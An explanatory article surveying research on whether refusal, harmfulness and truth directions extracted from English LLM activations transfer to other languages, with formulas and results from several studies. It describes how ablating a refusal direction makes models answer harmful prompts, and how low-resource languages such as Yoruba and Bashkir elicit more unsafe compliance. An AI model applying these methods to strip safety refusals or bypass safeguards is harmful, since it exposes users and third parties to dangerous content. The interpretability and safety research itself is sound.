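# Do refusal, harmfulness and truth directions extracted from English work in other languages?

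## What a concept direction is and what it means for one to transfer

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, passes them through dozens of layers of arithmetic, and uses the result to predict the next word. The numbers at any point partway through are called activations. Researchers have found that some abstract properties of the text correspond to straight lines in the space of activations. For example, activations on true statements lie, on average, to one side of those on false statements, and activations on requests for bomb-making instructions lie to one side of those on requests for cake recipes. A concept direction is a vector that points from one group to the other. Researchers can use it as a detector by measuring how far a new activation lies along it, or they can push activations along it while the model runs and observe how the model's behaviour changes.

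Most of these directions are extracted from English text. Safety training has also concentrated on English, as Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*. They found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave more unsafe answers in languages with less text online. But people use these models in scores of languages. Whether an English direction works on a prompt in Thai or Yoruba depends partly on what "works" means, because a direction can pass one reasonable check and fail another.

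### The residual stream

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector. Every layer then computes something and adds the result to that vector. The running sum, one vector per token, is the residual stream. If x is the vector for one token at the start of a layer, the layer does two things to it:

x̃ = x + Attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

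x at the next layer = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

The attention step brings in information from earlier in the text. The MLP, a small neural network, processes each token's vector separately. Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so later layers can use what earlier layers added. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model that many of the multilingual studies use, the vector has 4,096 entries.

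A direction is therefore identified by a layer and a token position. Chat templates add a few tokens after the user's request to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's. The model processes these post-instruction tokens after the whole request and before it starts to reply, so they are a natural place to look for a decision about whether to answer. Llama-3.1-8B has five of these tokens. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) got their most effective directions for that model from the first and the last.

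### Four formulas

The usual recipe is difference in means. Run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, record the activations at one layer and position, average each set, and subtract:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Nothing here needs training or optimisation. Dividing r by its own length gives r̂, which points the same way and has length 1. To remove the direction from an activation x, an operation known as ablation, compute

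x′ = x − r̂r̂ᵀx

The term r̂ᵀx is a single number, the distance x extends along r̂. Subtracting that much of r̂ leaves a vector with no component in that direction and everything else intact. Steering adds the direction instead:

x′ = x + αr

Here α sets the strength. Some papers put r̂ where this formula has r, so the same α can mean a gentle push in one paper and a hard one in another. The last formula changes nothing in the model and only takes a reading:

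score = xᵀr̂

A prompt counts as harmful if its score exceeds a threshold. This rule is the simplest kind of probe, a small classifier that researchers fit to activations.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) identified the refusal direction in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They applied the recipe to 128 harmful and 128 harmless English instructions, which gave one candidate vector for each layer and post-instruction position. They then tested these on 32 more prompts of each kind, looking for the candidate that best stopped refusals when ablated and caused them when added, with little effect on the model's other behaviour. They ablated the direction at all layers and positions so that later layers could not reintroduce it, but added it at only one layer. Across 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, ablation sharply reduced refusals of harmful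 requests, and addition made the models refuse harmless ones. For example, with the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

Refusal probably involves more than one direction, even in English. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, extracted a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and found them geometrically distinct, although steering with any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing too much. *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark study of multilingual safety, cites work by Wollschläger and colleagues that found cones of directions, each able to control refusal. A single direction is therefore a good way to control refusal, but if it fails to transfer to another language, the failure may be specific to that direction rather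 than true of refusal in general.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave the truth direction its standard form. They used LLaMA-2 models and simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". To find the relevant activations, they ran the model on a true statement about Toronto, copied its activations one at a time into a run on a false statement about Chicago, and checked whether the model's output shifted from FALSE towards TRUE. One influential group of activations was over the end of the statement and its closing punctuation. The truth direction is the mean activation there on true statements minus the mean on false ones. Their statements were all uncontroversial, so the result doesn't show whether the direction represents truth or what is commonly believed. It is less clear why a model would develop such a direction. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings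 in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one possible explanation. If true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements in the training text, a model that keeps track of truth predicts the next words better, and a one-layer toy model did learn to separate true from false statements this way.

### One vector, two names

Papers name these directions inconsistently, which can make their results appear to conflict when they do not. Arditi and colleagues and Wang and colleagues call the harmful-minus-harmless difference a refusal direction. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, perform the same subtraction, citing both papers for it, but call the result a harmfulness direction. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses "refusal direction" for a different subtraction, the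 mean over prompts the model refused minus the mean over prompts it did not.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguish a harmfulness direction from a refusal direction. They take the harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's instruction and the refusal direction at the last token of the whole prompt, including the template. They report that the cosine between the two is only about 0.1 in Llama 2, so the terms are not interchangeable. Aziz and colleagues, however, take their "harmfulness" direction at the final token, where Zhao and colleagues would look for refusal.

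The choice of prompts also makes the directions' names less precise. Wang and colleagues dropped from each language's harmful set the prompts that the model leaned towards answering, so their vector is the difference between refused harmful prompts and harmless ones. That filter should remove little in English, but it could remove much of the set in a language where the model rarely refuses.

The names below depend on how researchers use a direction. A refusal direction is one they chose because removing or adding it changes whether the model refuses. A harmfulness direction is one they use to detect whether a prompt is harmful, regardless of how the model responds. The same vector can be both. For example, Aziz and colleagues picked the layer where removing the vector reduced refusals most, then used the vector's scores to classify prompts.

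### Four tests of transfer

The quickest way to check an English direction against another language is to extract a direction from prompts in that language by the same method and take the cosine of the angle between the two. The cosine is 1 if they are parallel and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so even a moderate value such as 0.4 is far above chance. But the cosine ignores the lengths of the two vectors and the points they start from.

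Separation is a different matter. Here the researcher scores the foreign prompts along the English direction and asks whether the harmful ones come out higher than the harmless ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt outscores a random harmless one: 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on order. If every score in a language dropped by ten points, it would not move at all. (Wang and colleagues report a silhouette score, which measures how tightly harmful and harmless activations cluster in the full space. It does not involve the English direction, so it cannot stand in for this test.)

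A detector also needs a cut-off, which would stop working if scores dropped by ten points in another language. The threshold test applies the English cut-off unchanged to the other language. This test is the closest to practice, because a company that builds a monitor on English data and switches it on for all users is using the English cut-off for every language.

The remaining test measures behaviour. Researchers ablate or add the English direction while the model handles prompts in other languages, then count refusals. For harmful prompts, they often report the compliance rate, the share that the model answers. Ablation can't raise this rate much in a language where the model already complies with nearly everything. Adding the direction strongly enough can make a model refuse everything, so researchers use selectivity, the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones.

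Directions found in real models can pass some of these tests and fail others, even within one language. Marks and Tegmark compared difference-in-means truth directions with directions from logistic regression, a standard way to fit a probe. Both kinds of direction separated true from false translations of Spanish words about equally well. Marks and Tegmark then shifted the model's activations for false statements along each direction. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, with directions from statements about cities, difference in means scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13.

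An English direction can also change behaviour in another language when it is nearly perpendicular to the direction extracted from that language. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, found that the refusal direction extracted from Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, was almost perpendicular to the English one at the layer she used, with a cosine of about −0.01. Ablating the English direction still raised the model's compliance with harmful Bashkir prompts from 88% to 98%, a rise of 10 points out of a possible 12.

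### A worked example in two dimensions

In a simplified example, the residual stream has only two numbers. In English, harmless prompts average (0, 0) and harmful ones (4, 0), so r = (4, 0), r̂ = (1, 0), and a sensible threshold is 2, halfway between the averages. Individual prompts are normally distributed around their averages, with a standard deviation of 1 along each axis. The results for languages B and C are as follows.

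| | English | Language B | Language C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless mean | (0, 0) | (−1, 5) | (0, −5) |
| Harmful mean | (4, 0) | (1.5, 5) | (0, −1) |
| Direction from the language's own means | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Cosine with the English direction | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean English score, harmless and harmful | 0 and 4 | −1 and 1.5 | 0 and 0 |
| AUROC along the English direction | 0.998 | 0.96 | 0.5 |
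| Harmful prompts above the English threshold | 98% | 31% | 2% |

Language B passes the angle test perfectly and the separation test comfortably, but the English threshold misses more than two-thirds of its harmful prompts because their average score on the first coordinate is 1.5, just below the threshold. The 5 in the second coordinate has no effect, because the English direction does not use that coordinate. Moving the threshold to 0.25, halfway between B's harmful and harmless means, would catch 89% of harmful prompts while flagging 11% of harmless ones.

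In language C, harmful and harmless prompts get the same scores along the English direction, so no threshold can separate them. The two groups are as far apart as they are in English, but along the second axis. A probe fitted in C with a cut-off of −3 on that axis would detect 98% of the harmful prompts. A researcher who tried only the English direction might wrongly conclude that the model has no representation of harm in C.

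Suppose the toy model refuses whenever the first coordinate exceeds 2. In B it refuses 31% of harmful prompts, and ablating the English direction reduces that to zero. Adding 1.75 units of r̂ makes it refuse 89% of harmful prompts but only 11% of harmless ones, a selectivity of about 79 points. In C, adding 2 units makes it refuse half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones. The selectivity there is zero, but a test that used only harmful prompts would count this as a successful transfer.

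### High-, medium- and low-resource languages

Studies of transfer usually sort languages by how much text exists to train on. The most common scheme in safety work comes from Deng and colleagues, who followed earlier work by Lai and colleagues and used each language's share of Common Crawl, a large public scrape of the web. Languages above 1% are high-resource, those from 0.1% to 1% are medium, and those below 0.1% are low. Aziz and colleagues use the same cut-offs because developers seldom publish their training data, but they call the measure a coarse proxy. A language's category has little to do with how many people speak it. Vietnamese is high-resource, while Bengali, which has some 285 million native speakers by Deng's figure, is low-resource.

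*The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) instead sorts languages into six classes by how much unlabelled text they have, measured in Wikipedia pages, and how many labelled datasets they have in two large catalogues. Class 5, the best-resourced, has seven languages, including English, Spanish and Japanese. Class 0 has 2,191, or 88% of those classified. Bengali is in class 3, around the middle, and Korean, which is medium-resource by web share, is in class 4.

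Other schemes add to the confusion. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) defines five levels using eleven dimensions, while *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) uses two groups, high-resource and everything else, and puts Korean in the second. In *A Cross-Language Investigation into Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) say they sort languages by Common Crawl data and list Chinese as low-resource, but Deng and Aziz classify it as high-resource using the same corpus. In *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, Nigatu, Tonja and colleagues (2024) read 150 papers that use the term "low-resource" and found no agreed definition. Some authors meant a shortage of data, which could be labelled, unlabelled or benchmark data. Others meant missing software tools, few trained linguists, or a language's exclusion from schools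 and government.

For refusal directions, a language counts as safety-aligned if a particular model reliably refuses harmful prompts in it. A language's tier doesn't measure this. Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B answered 25% of harmful prompts in Japanese, which is in Joshi's top class, but under 3% in Italian, which is one class lower.

The labels matter most when a paper claims that a direction transfers regardless of resource level, as Wang and colleagues do. A footnote describes three of their 14 languages, Polish, Thai and Yoruba, as mid- and low-resource. But Polish is high-resource by Common Crawl share. Ivanova puts Polish in Joshi's class 4, Thai in class 3 and Yoruba in class 2, and argues that only Yoruba is indisputably low-resource. Yoruba is also the only one of the 14 languages in which all three models that Wang and colleagues checked answered more than half of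 the harmful prompts.

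## Removing and adding the English refusal direction in other languages

Wang and colleagues tested whether a refusal direction extracted from English also controls refusal in other languages. They also tested a stronger claim, which they call universality, that a direction extracted from any language the model handles would work about as well. They concluded that both claims hold for safety-aligned languages. Later experiments mostly support the claim about English, but whether the claim about other source languages holds depends heavily on what counts as safety-aligned and on which prompts the researchers averaged.

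### The PolyRefuse experiment

Wang and colleagues built their dataset, PolyRefuse, from the English prompts that Arditi and colleagues had used, which were harmful requests from three public test collections and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. They used Google Translate to put these into German, Dutch, Spanish, French, Italian, Polish, Russian, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Thai and Yoruba. Every language therefore has the same requests, so a model that refuses less in Thai than in English isn't doing so because the Thai requests are milder, unless translation made them milder. To check the translations, they translated the prompts back into English and scored how close the meaning was to the original, with 100 for a perfect match. Dutch scored 91 and Yoruba 72. Aziz and colleagues, who later extended the dataset to 23 languages, got about 96 and 92 with a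 similar check, so the Yoruba prompts may have kept more of their meaning than the score of 72 suggests.

For each language, Wang and colleagues followed the recipe of Arditi and colleagues, with 128 prompts of each kind. To choose one vector from the candidates, they used small validation sets and a refusal score that depends only on the first token of the model's reply:

refusal score = ln P − ln(1 − P)

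Here P is the total probability that the model gives to tokens that typically open a refusal in that language. In English the token is usually "I", as in "I cannot", and in German "Ich". The score is zero when P is 0.5, about 2.2 when P is 0.9, and about −2.2 when P is 0.1. The measure is crude because a helpful answer can also begin with "I", but it avoids generating and judging a full reply for every candidate. The candidate whose removal lowered the score most became the refusal direction for that language. The best candidates came from the middle layers or a little later, around layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B and layers 19 to 23 in Gemma-2-9B.

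Removing a vector can also damage the model in ways unrelated to refusal. Wang and colleagues therefore discarded any candidate whose removal changed the first-token probabilities by more than 0.2 in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the English direction they chose cut refusals of harmful prompts from 99% to 2%, while the model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell only from 68.5 to 68.0. But the capability tests they report are in English, so they don't show whether the model got worse at Thai or Yoruba.

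The final test used 572 harmful prompts per language. Wang and colleagues translated the replies into English and had WildGuard, an open moderation model, label each as a refusal or as compliance. A reply labeled as compliance can still be harmless. In one of their examples, Gemma-2-9B received a Korean request for a social media campaign mocking overweight people. With the direction removed, it stopped refusing but wrote a campaign that encouraged people to feel good about their bodies. Wang and colleagues say such cases are a fairly small fraction of the total.

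Before any intervention, the three models they examined most closely answered these percentages of the harmful prompts:

| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Japanese | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9 | 3.5 | 11.9 | 10.0 | 25.0 | 29.2 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6 | 13.5 | 14.9 | 21.0 | 22.2 | 23.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 7.9 | 56.6 |

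### What removing a direction did

Removing the English direction raised compliance in every language, in models from four families (Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2). Even models that had refused reliably across languages, such as Gemma-2-9B, lost most of their refusals. Compliance was already higher in Yoruba, but it still rose from 57% to 87% in Gemma-2-9B. That means the model's refusal rate in Yoruba fell from 43% to 13%, so about 70% of those refusals depended on a direction that Wang and colleagues had found using only English text.

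They then repeated the test with directions from German, Chinese and Thai, which differ in script and language family. Removing any one of the three raised compliance to around 90% or more in all the safety-aligned languages, and above 90% in Yoruba on Gemma. Directions from Japanese, Korean and Russian also transferred well. The Yoruba direction had little effect on most other languages, though it did somewhat better in Gemma, the model that refuses most often in Yoruba.

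A language evidently doesn't need near-perfect refusals to yield a working refusal direction. Wang and colleagues chose German, Chinese and Thai as source languages partly because they were safety-aligned, but Qwen2.5-7B's compliance in all three is above 10%, the level they highlight as a sign of vulnerability. Llama answers 29% of harmful prompts in Korean, and the Korean direction still transferred. The method stops working somewhere between that rate and Llama's 83% in Yoruba.

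*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) suggests that removal can be uneven even among well-resourced languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues tested two public Llama models from which others had already removed a refusal direction, using 1,400 harmful prompts in each of 12 European languages. The smaller model gave harmful answers to 75% of the English prompts and 79% of the Polish ones, but only 26% of the German ones. The larger model gave harmful answers to 81% of the English prompts and 50% of the German ones. These rates count harmful answers, a stricter standard than compliance, and Krasnodębska and colleagues do not state which language the direction came from. The German result is therefore a reason for caution about "near-perfect" transfer, but it isn't a direct test of the English direction.

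### Only refused prompts went into the average

Wang and colleagues removed harmful prompts with negative refusal scores from each language's set, so that the activations would relate to refusal. This may have left very few prompts in Yoruba. They do not report how many passed, but Aziz and colleagues describe a version of PolyRefuse with 260 harmful training prompts per language. If Wang and colleagues started with the same number, and if the score predicts whether the model refuses, the filter would have kept only the roughly 44 Yoruba prompts that Llama was about to refuse, around a third of the 128 that the method calls for.

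This filter narrows what universality means. If directions from different languages are interchangeable, then a model that refuses does so in much the same way in every language. But this doesn't show how often the model refuses harmful prompts in each language, and the safety gap between languages is a difference in that rate. A model could have a perfectly universal refusal direction and still answer four out of five harmful prompts in Yoruba.

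The filter has little effect on the results for the English direction, because English loses few prompts and every language kept all 572 test prompts. It matters more for directions extracted from languages such as Yoruba. It helps in one way, because only prompts close to refusal go into the average, but it may leave too few of them for the average to be reliable. If a direction from such a language fails to transfer, there may have been no refusal signal to find, or too few examples to detect it.

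### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clear failure, so it was hard to tell whether the cause was peculiar to that language. Ivanova repeated the experiment on one model, Qwen2.5-14B, with three more languages: Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik (a close relative of Persian written in Cyrillic). She chose them partly because her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian helped her check the machine translations. She was least confident about Bashkir, because her knowledge of those languages was least useful for it.

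Before any intervention, the model answered 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Ivanova calls Belarusian partially aligned, and Bashkir and Tajik strongly misaligned. She then extracted a refusal direction from each language and tested the removal of each direction on prompts in all four. The table gives the resulting compliance rates and, in brackets, a normalised effect that the next part explains.

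| Direction removed | English prompts | Belarusian prompts | Bashkir prompts | Tajik prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% (1.00) | 99.8% (1.00) | 97.7% (0.81) | 99.1% (0.89) |
| Belarusian | 93.2% (0.93) | 95.5% (0.94) | 89.5% (0.13) | 96.5% (0.56) |
| Bashkir | 5.9% (0.01) | 43.9% (0.25) | 72.2% (−1.30) | 84.6% (−0.91) |
| Tajik | 33.2% (0.30) | 71.9% (0.63) | 88.6% (0.06) | 92.0% (0.00) |

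The English direction works on all four languages. The Belarusian direction works nearly as well, except on Bashkir, even though Belarusian is a low-resource language and the model already answers a quarter of harmful prompts in it. The Bashkir direction has almost no effect on English and the Tajik direction has a limited one, so transfer depends on which language the direction comes from. Compliance again slightly overstates harm. With the English direction removed, the model answered over 99% of the Belarusian prompts, but Ivanova counts 91% of the attacks as successful.

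In the table, removing the English direction eliminated about four-fifths of the few refusals that occur in Bashkir, so these refusals seem to depend largely on the same direction as English ones rather than on a separate mechanism. The extraction method still failed to find that direction from Bashkir prompts. By the same rough estimate as for Yoruba, the filter would have left about 31 usable harmful prompts in Bashkir and 21 in Tajik. On this reading, the mechanism is fairly universal, but researchers can't recover it from every language.

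Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reject a universal refusal direction for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili without intervening on a model. Their main reason is that the directions extracted from those languages point a different way from the English one. But the Bashkir direction is also nearly perpendicular to the English one, and removing the English direction still reduces refusal in Bashkir.

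### Measuring against the room left

High baselines make the raw changes misleading: removing the English direction added 75 percentage points in Belarusian and only 10 in Bashkir, where little more was possible. Ivanova corrects for this ceiling by dividing each change by the largest rise that was possible:

Δ = (after − before) / (1 − before)

When compliance rises, Δ is the share of the model's refusals that became answers after the direction was removed. For the English direction, Δ is (0.998 − 0.247) / (1 − 0.247) = 1.00 in Belarusian and (0.977 − 0.879) / (1 − 0.879) = 0.81 in Bashkir. These values are much closer to each other than the raw increases in compliance, which are 0.751 and 0.098.

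The correction behaves badly when compliance falls. Removing the Bashkir direction on Bashkir prompts gives

Δ = (0.722 − 0.879) / (1 − 0.879) = −0.157 / 0.121 = −1.30

The Bashkir value of −1.30 corresponds to a fall of about 16 percentage points in the share of prompts answered. Before the removal, the model answered 87.9% of the 572 prompts, or 503, and refused 69. Afterwards it answered 413, which is 90 fewer, and −90/69 is −1.30. The same loss of 90 answers in Belarusian, which started with 431 refusals, would have given −0.21. The measure can never go above 1, but in Bashkir it would fall to −7.3 if the model refused every prompt. Negative values from different languages are therefore not comparable with each other or with the positive ones.

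The fall in compliance is probably real, since the 95% confidence interval for the new rate runs from 68% to 76%, well below the starting rate. It is odd that removing a supposed refusal direction made the model refuse more. Ivanova describes directions from strongly misaligned languages as too weak or noisy to control refusal reliably, but removing a direction that did nothing would have left compliance unchanged. Perhaps this one carries something the model needs to answer in Bashkir, though her experiment doesn't show whether it does.

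Dividing by a small headroom also magnifies noise. The value of 0.13 for the Belarusian direction on Bashkir comes from nine extra answers, and the confidence interval for that rate includes the baseline, so the effect could easily be zero. For the Tajik direction on Tajik, the confidence interval for compliance is only about two points either way, but dividing by a headroom of 8 points turns this into roughly ±0.26.

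With the correction, the Tajik direction looks more effective in languages where compliance had plenty of room to rise. Removing it raised compliance in Belarusian from 25% to 72%, or 63% of the available room, and in English from 5% to 33%. These effects are large and have narrow intervals, although Ivanova concludes that neither the Tajik nor the Bashkir direction reliably changes refusal in any language she tested. The effects may not be specific to refusal, because removing a vector can also lower refusals by damaging the model. As a control, Wang and colleagues removed a vector that their selection method had not picked, taken from an early layer of Llama. English refusals fell from 99% to 55%, but the model's score on a science reasoning test also fell, from 52 to 33. Ivanova reports no comparison of this kind, so it remains unclear what the Tajik direction contains.

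The baseline compliance rate, and therefore how far it can rise, depends on who judges the replies. Aziz and colleagues ran the same three models as Wang and colleagues on 572 harmful prompts per language but used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They found 33% compliance for Gemma in Yoruba, where Wang and colleagues found 57%, but 43% for Llama in Japanese, where Wang and colleagues found 25%. They also tested harmless prompts. In Yoruba, Gemma refused 30% of these and Qwen 40%, compared with under 3% in every high-resource language. Some Yoruba refusals may therefore occur because the model doesn't understand the request, not because it detects harm. Part of what looks like a weak safety mechanism in Yoruba could be this confusion, and a test that uses only harmful prompts can't separate the two.

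### Adding the direction

Removing a direction shows whether existing refusals depend on it, but adding it is needed to show whether it can produce new ones. Wang and colleagues added the English, German and Thai directions in turn, and compliance with harmful prompts fell to nearly zero in most languages. With the English direction, Gemma-2-9B answered none of the harmful prompts in most languages, though in Yoruba compliance only fell from 58% to 28%.

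Ivanova found the same pattern on Qwen2.5-14B. Adding the English direction lowered compliance from 24.7% to about 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. The addition stopped roughly half of the answers in Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik. Removing the direction, by contrast, eliminated 81% of refusals in Bashkir and 89% in Tajik. The English direction seems to be necessary for most refusals in these languages, but adding it is often not enough to cause one.

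Wang and colleagues explain the Yoruba result by saying that refusal is hard to induce or remove where the concept of safety alignment doesn't exist. The claim about removal doesn't fit their own data very well, since removal worked on most of Gemma's Yoruba refusals. A simpler possibility is that they added too small a multiple of the direction. Aziz and colleagues found that lower-resource languages need a larger multiple before refusals peak.

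Both studies report the addition results only for harmful prompts, so we don't know whether adding the direction also makes the model refuse harmless ones. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, tested both kinds of prompt when they steered a model built for Indian languages. They restored refusal for 65% of the harmful prompts the model had answered while blocking 4% of harmless ones, but they used a harmfulness direction taken from the prompt, not the English refusal direction. The drop to 41% or 28% shows that the English refusal direction makes the model refuse more, but finding out whether it does so selectively would require testing it on harmless prompts in Bashkir or Yoruba.

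### Pooling ten languages

The English refusal direction may transfer well without being the most effective one. Aziz and colleagues pooled activations from ten high-resource languages, including English, and computed a single difference in means. They removed this pooled direction from a single layer at a time and compared the results with those from removing the English direction. The pooled direction reduced refusals of harmful prompts more in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and by about the same amount in Llama-3.1-8B. At the best layer, refusals fell to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two.

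A simple model shows why pooling could help. Suppose each language's direction is the sum of a shared part and an equally long part specific to that language, and the specific parts are orthogonal to each other and to the shared part. Each language's direction then has a cosine of 1/√2, or 0.71, with the shared part. Averaging ten languages keeps the shared part at full length and shrinks the specific part by a factor of √10, which raises the cosine to 1/√1.1, or 0.95. Real directions don't fit these assumptions exactly, and the gain could also come from having more prompts in the average. If the model is roughly right, the English direction contains a component specific to English that is unrelated to refusal.

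This is consistent with the strong effects that Wang and colleagues found with English alone, because they removed the direction at every layer. Removing it at a single layer is a weaker intervention and more likely to expose small differences between directions. Aziz and colleagues ran the comparison only on prompts in the ten high-resource languages, all of which had contributed to the pooled direction. It shows that the pooled direction fits those languages better on average, but not whether it would work better than the English direction on Yoruba or Amharic.

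### English and Chinese in a diffusion model

All the models so far write one token after another. A masked diffusion language model starts with a reply made of blanks and fills them in over several rounds, processing the whole text at once. Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tested whether a refusal direction transfers between languages in one such model, LLaDA-8B. Its developers trained it mainly on English, Chinese and code.

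They extracted the direction much as Arditi and colleagues had, again leaving out harmful prompts that the model did not refuse, and tested it on 100 harmful requests. They measured the share of replies containing a stock refusal phrase and the share that Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, rated as safe. Removing the English direction cut stock refusals to Chinese prompts from 97% to 1% and safe replies from 99% to 31%. Removing a direction extracted from Chinese prompts cut stock refusals to English prompts from 86% to 3% and safe replies from 100% to 9%.

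Transfer is therefore strong both ways, though it may be slightly weaker from English to Chinese than from English to English, where only 16% of replies remained safe. Small differences like this one deserve some caution because the unmodified model's rate of stock refusals on English prompts is reported as 97% in the main experiment and 86% in the Chinese-to-English one, and Shnaidman and colleagues do not explain the difference. The test also covers only the two languages the model knows best, so it extends the result for well-resourced languages to a new kind of model but provides no evidence about low-resource ones.

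They also tried the LLaDA direction on Llama-3-8B, an ordinary left-to-right model, and saw no measurable change. They take this as a sign that refusal directions depend on the architecture, but it may just be because the two models were trained separately. Nothing in training makes a direction in one model's activations correspond to the same direction in another's, so the vector would probably have failed even between two models of the same type. English and Chinese prompts in LLaDA, by contrast, pass through the same weights.

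## Shared representations in the middle layers and the angles between languages

It is easier to explain why an English direction would work in Thai if the model, at some depth, represents the meaning of a request in much the same way across languages. Using the same weights for every language doesn't guarantee this, because a model could handle each language in its own region of activation space, with a separate direction for harm in each. Evidence for shared representations has built up since 2024 and is fairly good for languages the model knows well. The measured angles between languages are less consistent, ranging from nearly parallel to perpendicular, partly because of how researchers built their vectors.

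### From the input language to shared meaning and back

Much of the recent work starts from *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), in which Wendler and colleagues studied Llama 2. As *LangFIR* (2026) summarises their result, early layers encode general features of the words, middle layers map them into a concept space aligned with English, and late layers shift towards the tokens of the output language. Dumas and colleagues later copied activations from one run of a model into another, which let them separate the concept from the language.

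A common tool in this work, the logit lens, takes the activation at a middle layer and applies the model's final step directly to it, turning the vector into a word. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, applied it to Llama-3.1-70B while the model wrote a French sentence about a boat on a calm lake. The English words for water, lake and sun appeared in the intermediate layers before the model wrote "eau", "lac" and "soleil". Articles and prepositions mostly did not appear in English first. When the models wrote Mandarin, the share of words that passed through English ranged from 41% in Aya-23-35B, a model trained on 23 languages, to 71% in Gemma-2-27B, trained mainly on English.

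Schut and colleagues conclude that the shared space leans towards English. English directions should therefore have an advantage, whereas in a neutral space a direction from any language should work about equally well everywhere. They tested this by steering models towards a topic, such as animals, while the models wrote in a language other than English. Vectors built from English sentences worked better than vectors built from sentences in the output language.

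*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion without looking for English words. It measures how much the nearest neighbours of a sentence in one language overlap with the nearest neighbours of its translation in the other. In LLaMA3-8B and Aya Expanse 8B, the overlap between English and Italian, Dutch, Japanese or Korean was highest in the middle layers.

Kompella and Mahajan trained a probe on the Indian model Sarvam-30B to tell which of six languages a prompt was in: English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil or Malayalam. The probe was right 99.6% of the time at layer 1, only 40% at layer 11, and 96% at layer 18, the last. Guessing would give 17%. Harmful and harmless prompts became linearly separable in the same middle layers where the language was hardest to identify.

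### Language stays readable while meaning is shared

Other models do not show this dip. Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, trained probes to distinguish English, Spanish, French, German and Chinese at every layer of six models. Five of the models average between 93% and 96% accuracy, while GPT-OSS-20B averages 85.5% and only 72% on Chinese, so the paper slightly overstates its results when it reports accuracy above 90% everywhere after the initial embedding. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, tested up to 200 languages in the small Llama 3.2 1B. Their classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 when perfect, was 0.91 at the first layer and never fell below 0.88. In the middle layer, at least 98% of Spanish, Portuguese and French sentences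 lay closest to the average for their own language, even though the three sets were translations of each other.

It is not clear why Sarvam-30B is different. Its developers built it around Indian languages, which may have led it to represent languages in a more shared format. The amount of data may also matter. Kim and Lee trained their probes on 5,000 sentences per language, while Kompella and Mahajan used about 100 prompt pairs, and a small sample can miss a faint signal. Even in Sarvam, 40% is more than twice chance, so some information about the language remains.

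None of this rules out a shared harm direction, because one vector can hold both kinds of information. Suppose the activation for a prompt in language L is

x = m_L + h·r + other content

where m_L is a vector that depends only on the language, r is a harm direction common to all languages, and h is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one. A language probe can read m_L perfectly. Subtracting the harmless mean from the harmful mean cancels m_L and leaves r, as long as the other content averages out. Language B in the two-dimensional example behaves this way: it sits five units away from English on the second axis, so a probe could always identify it, yet its harm direction is parallel to the English one.

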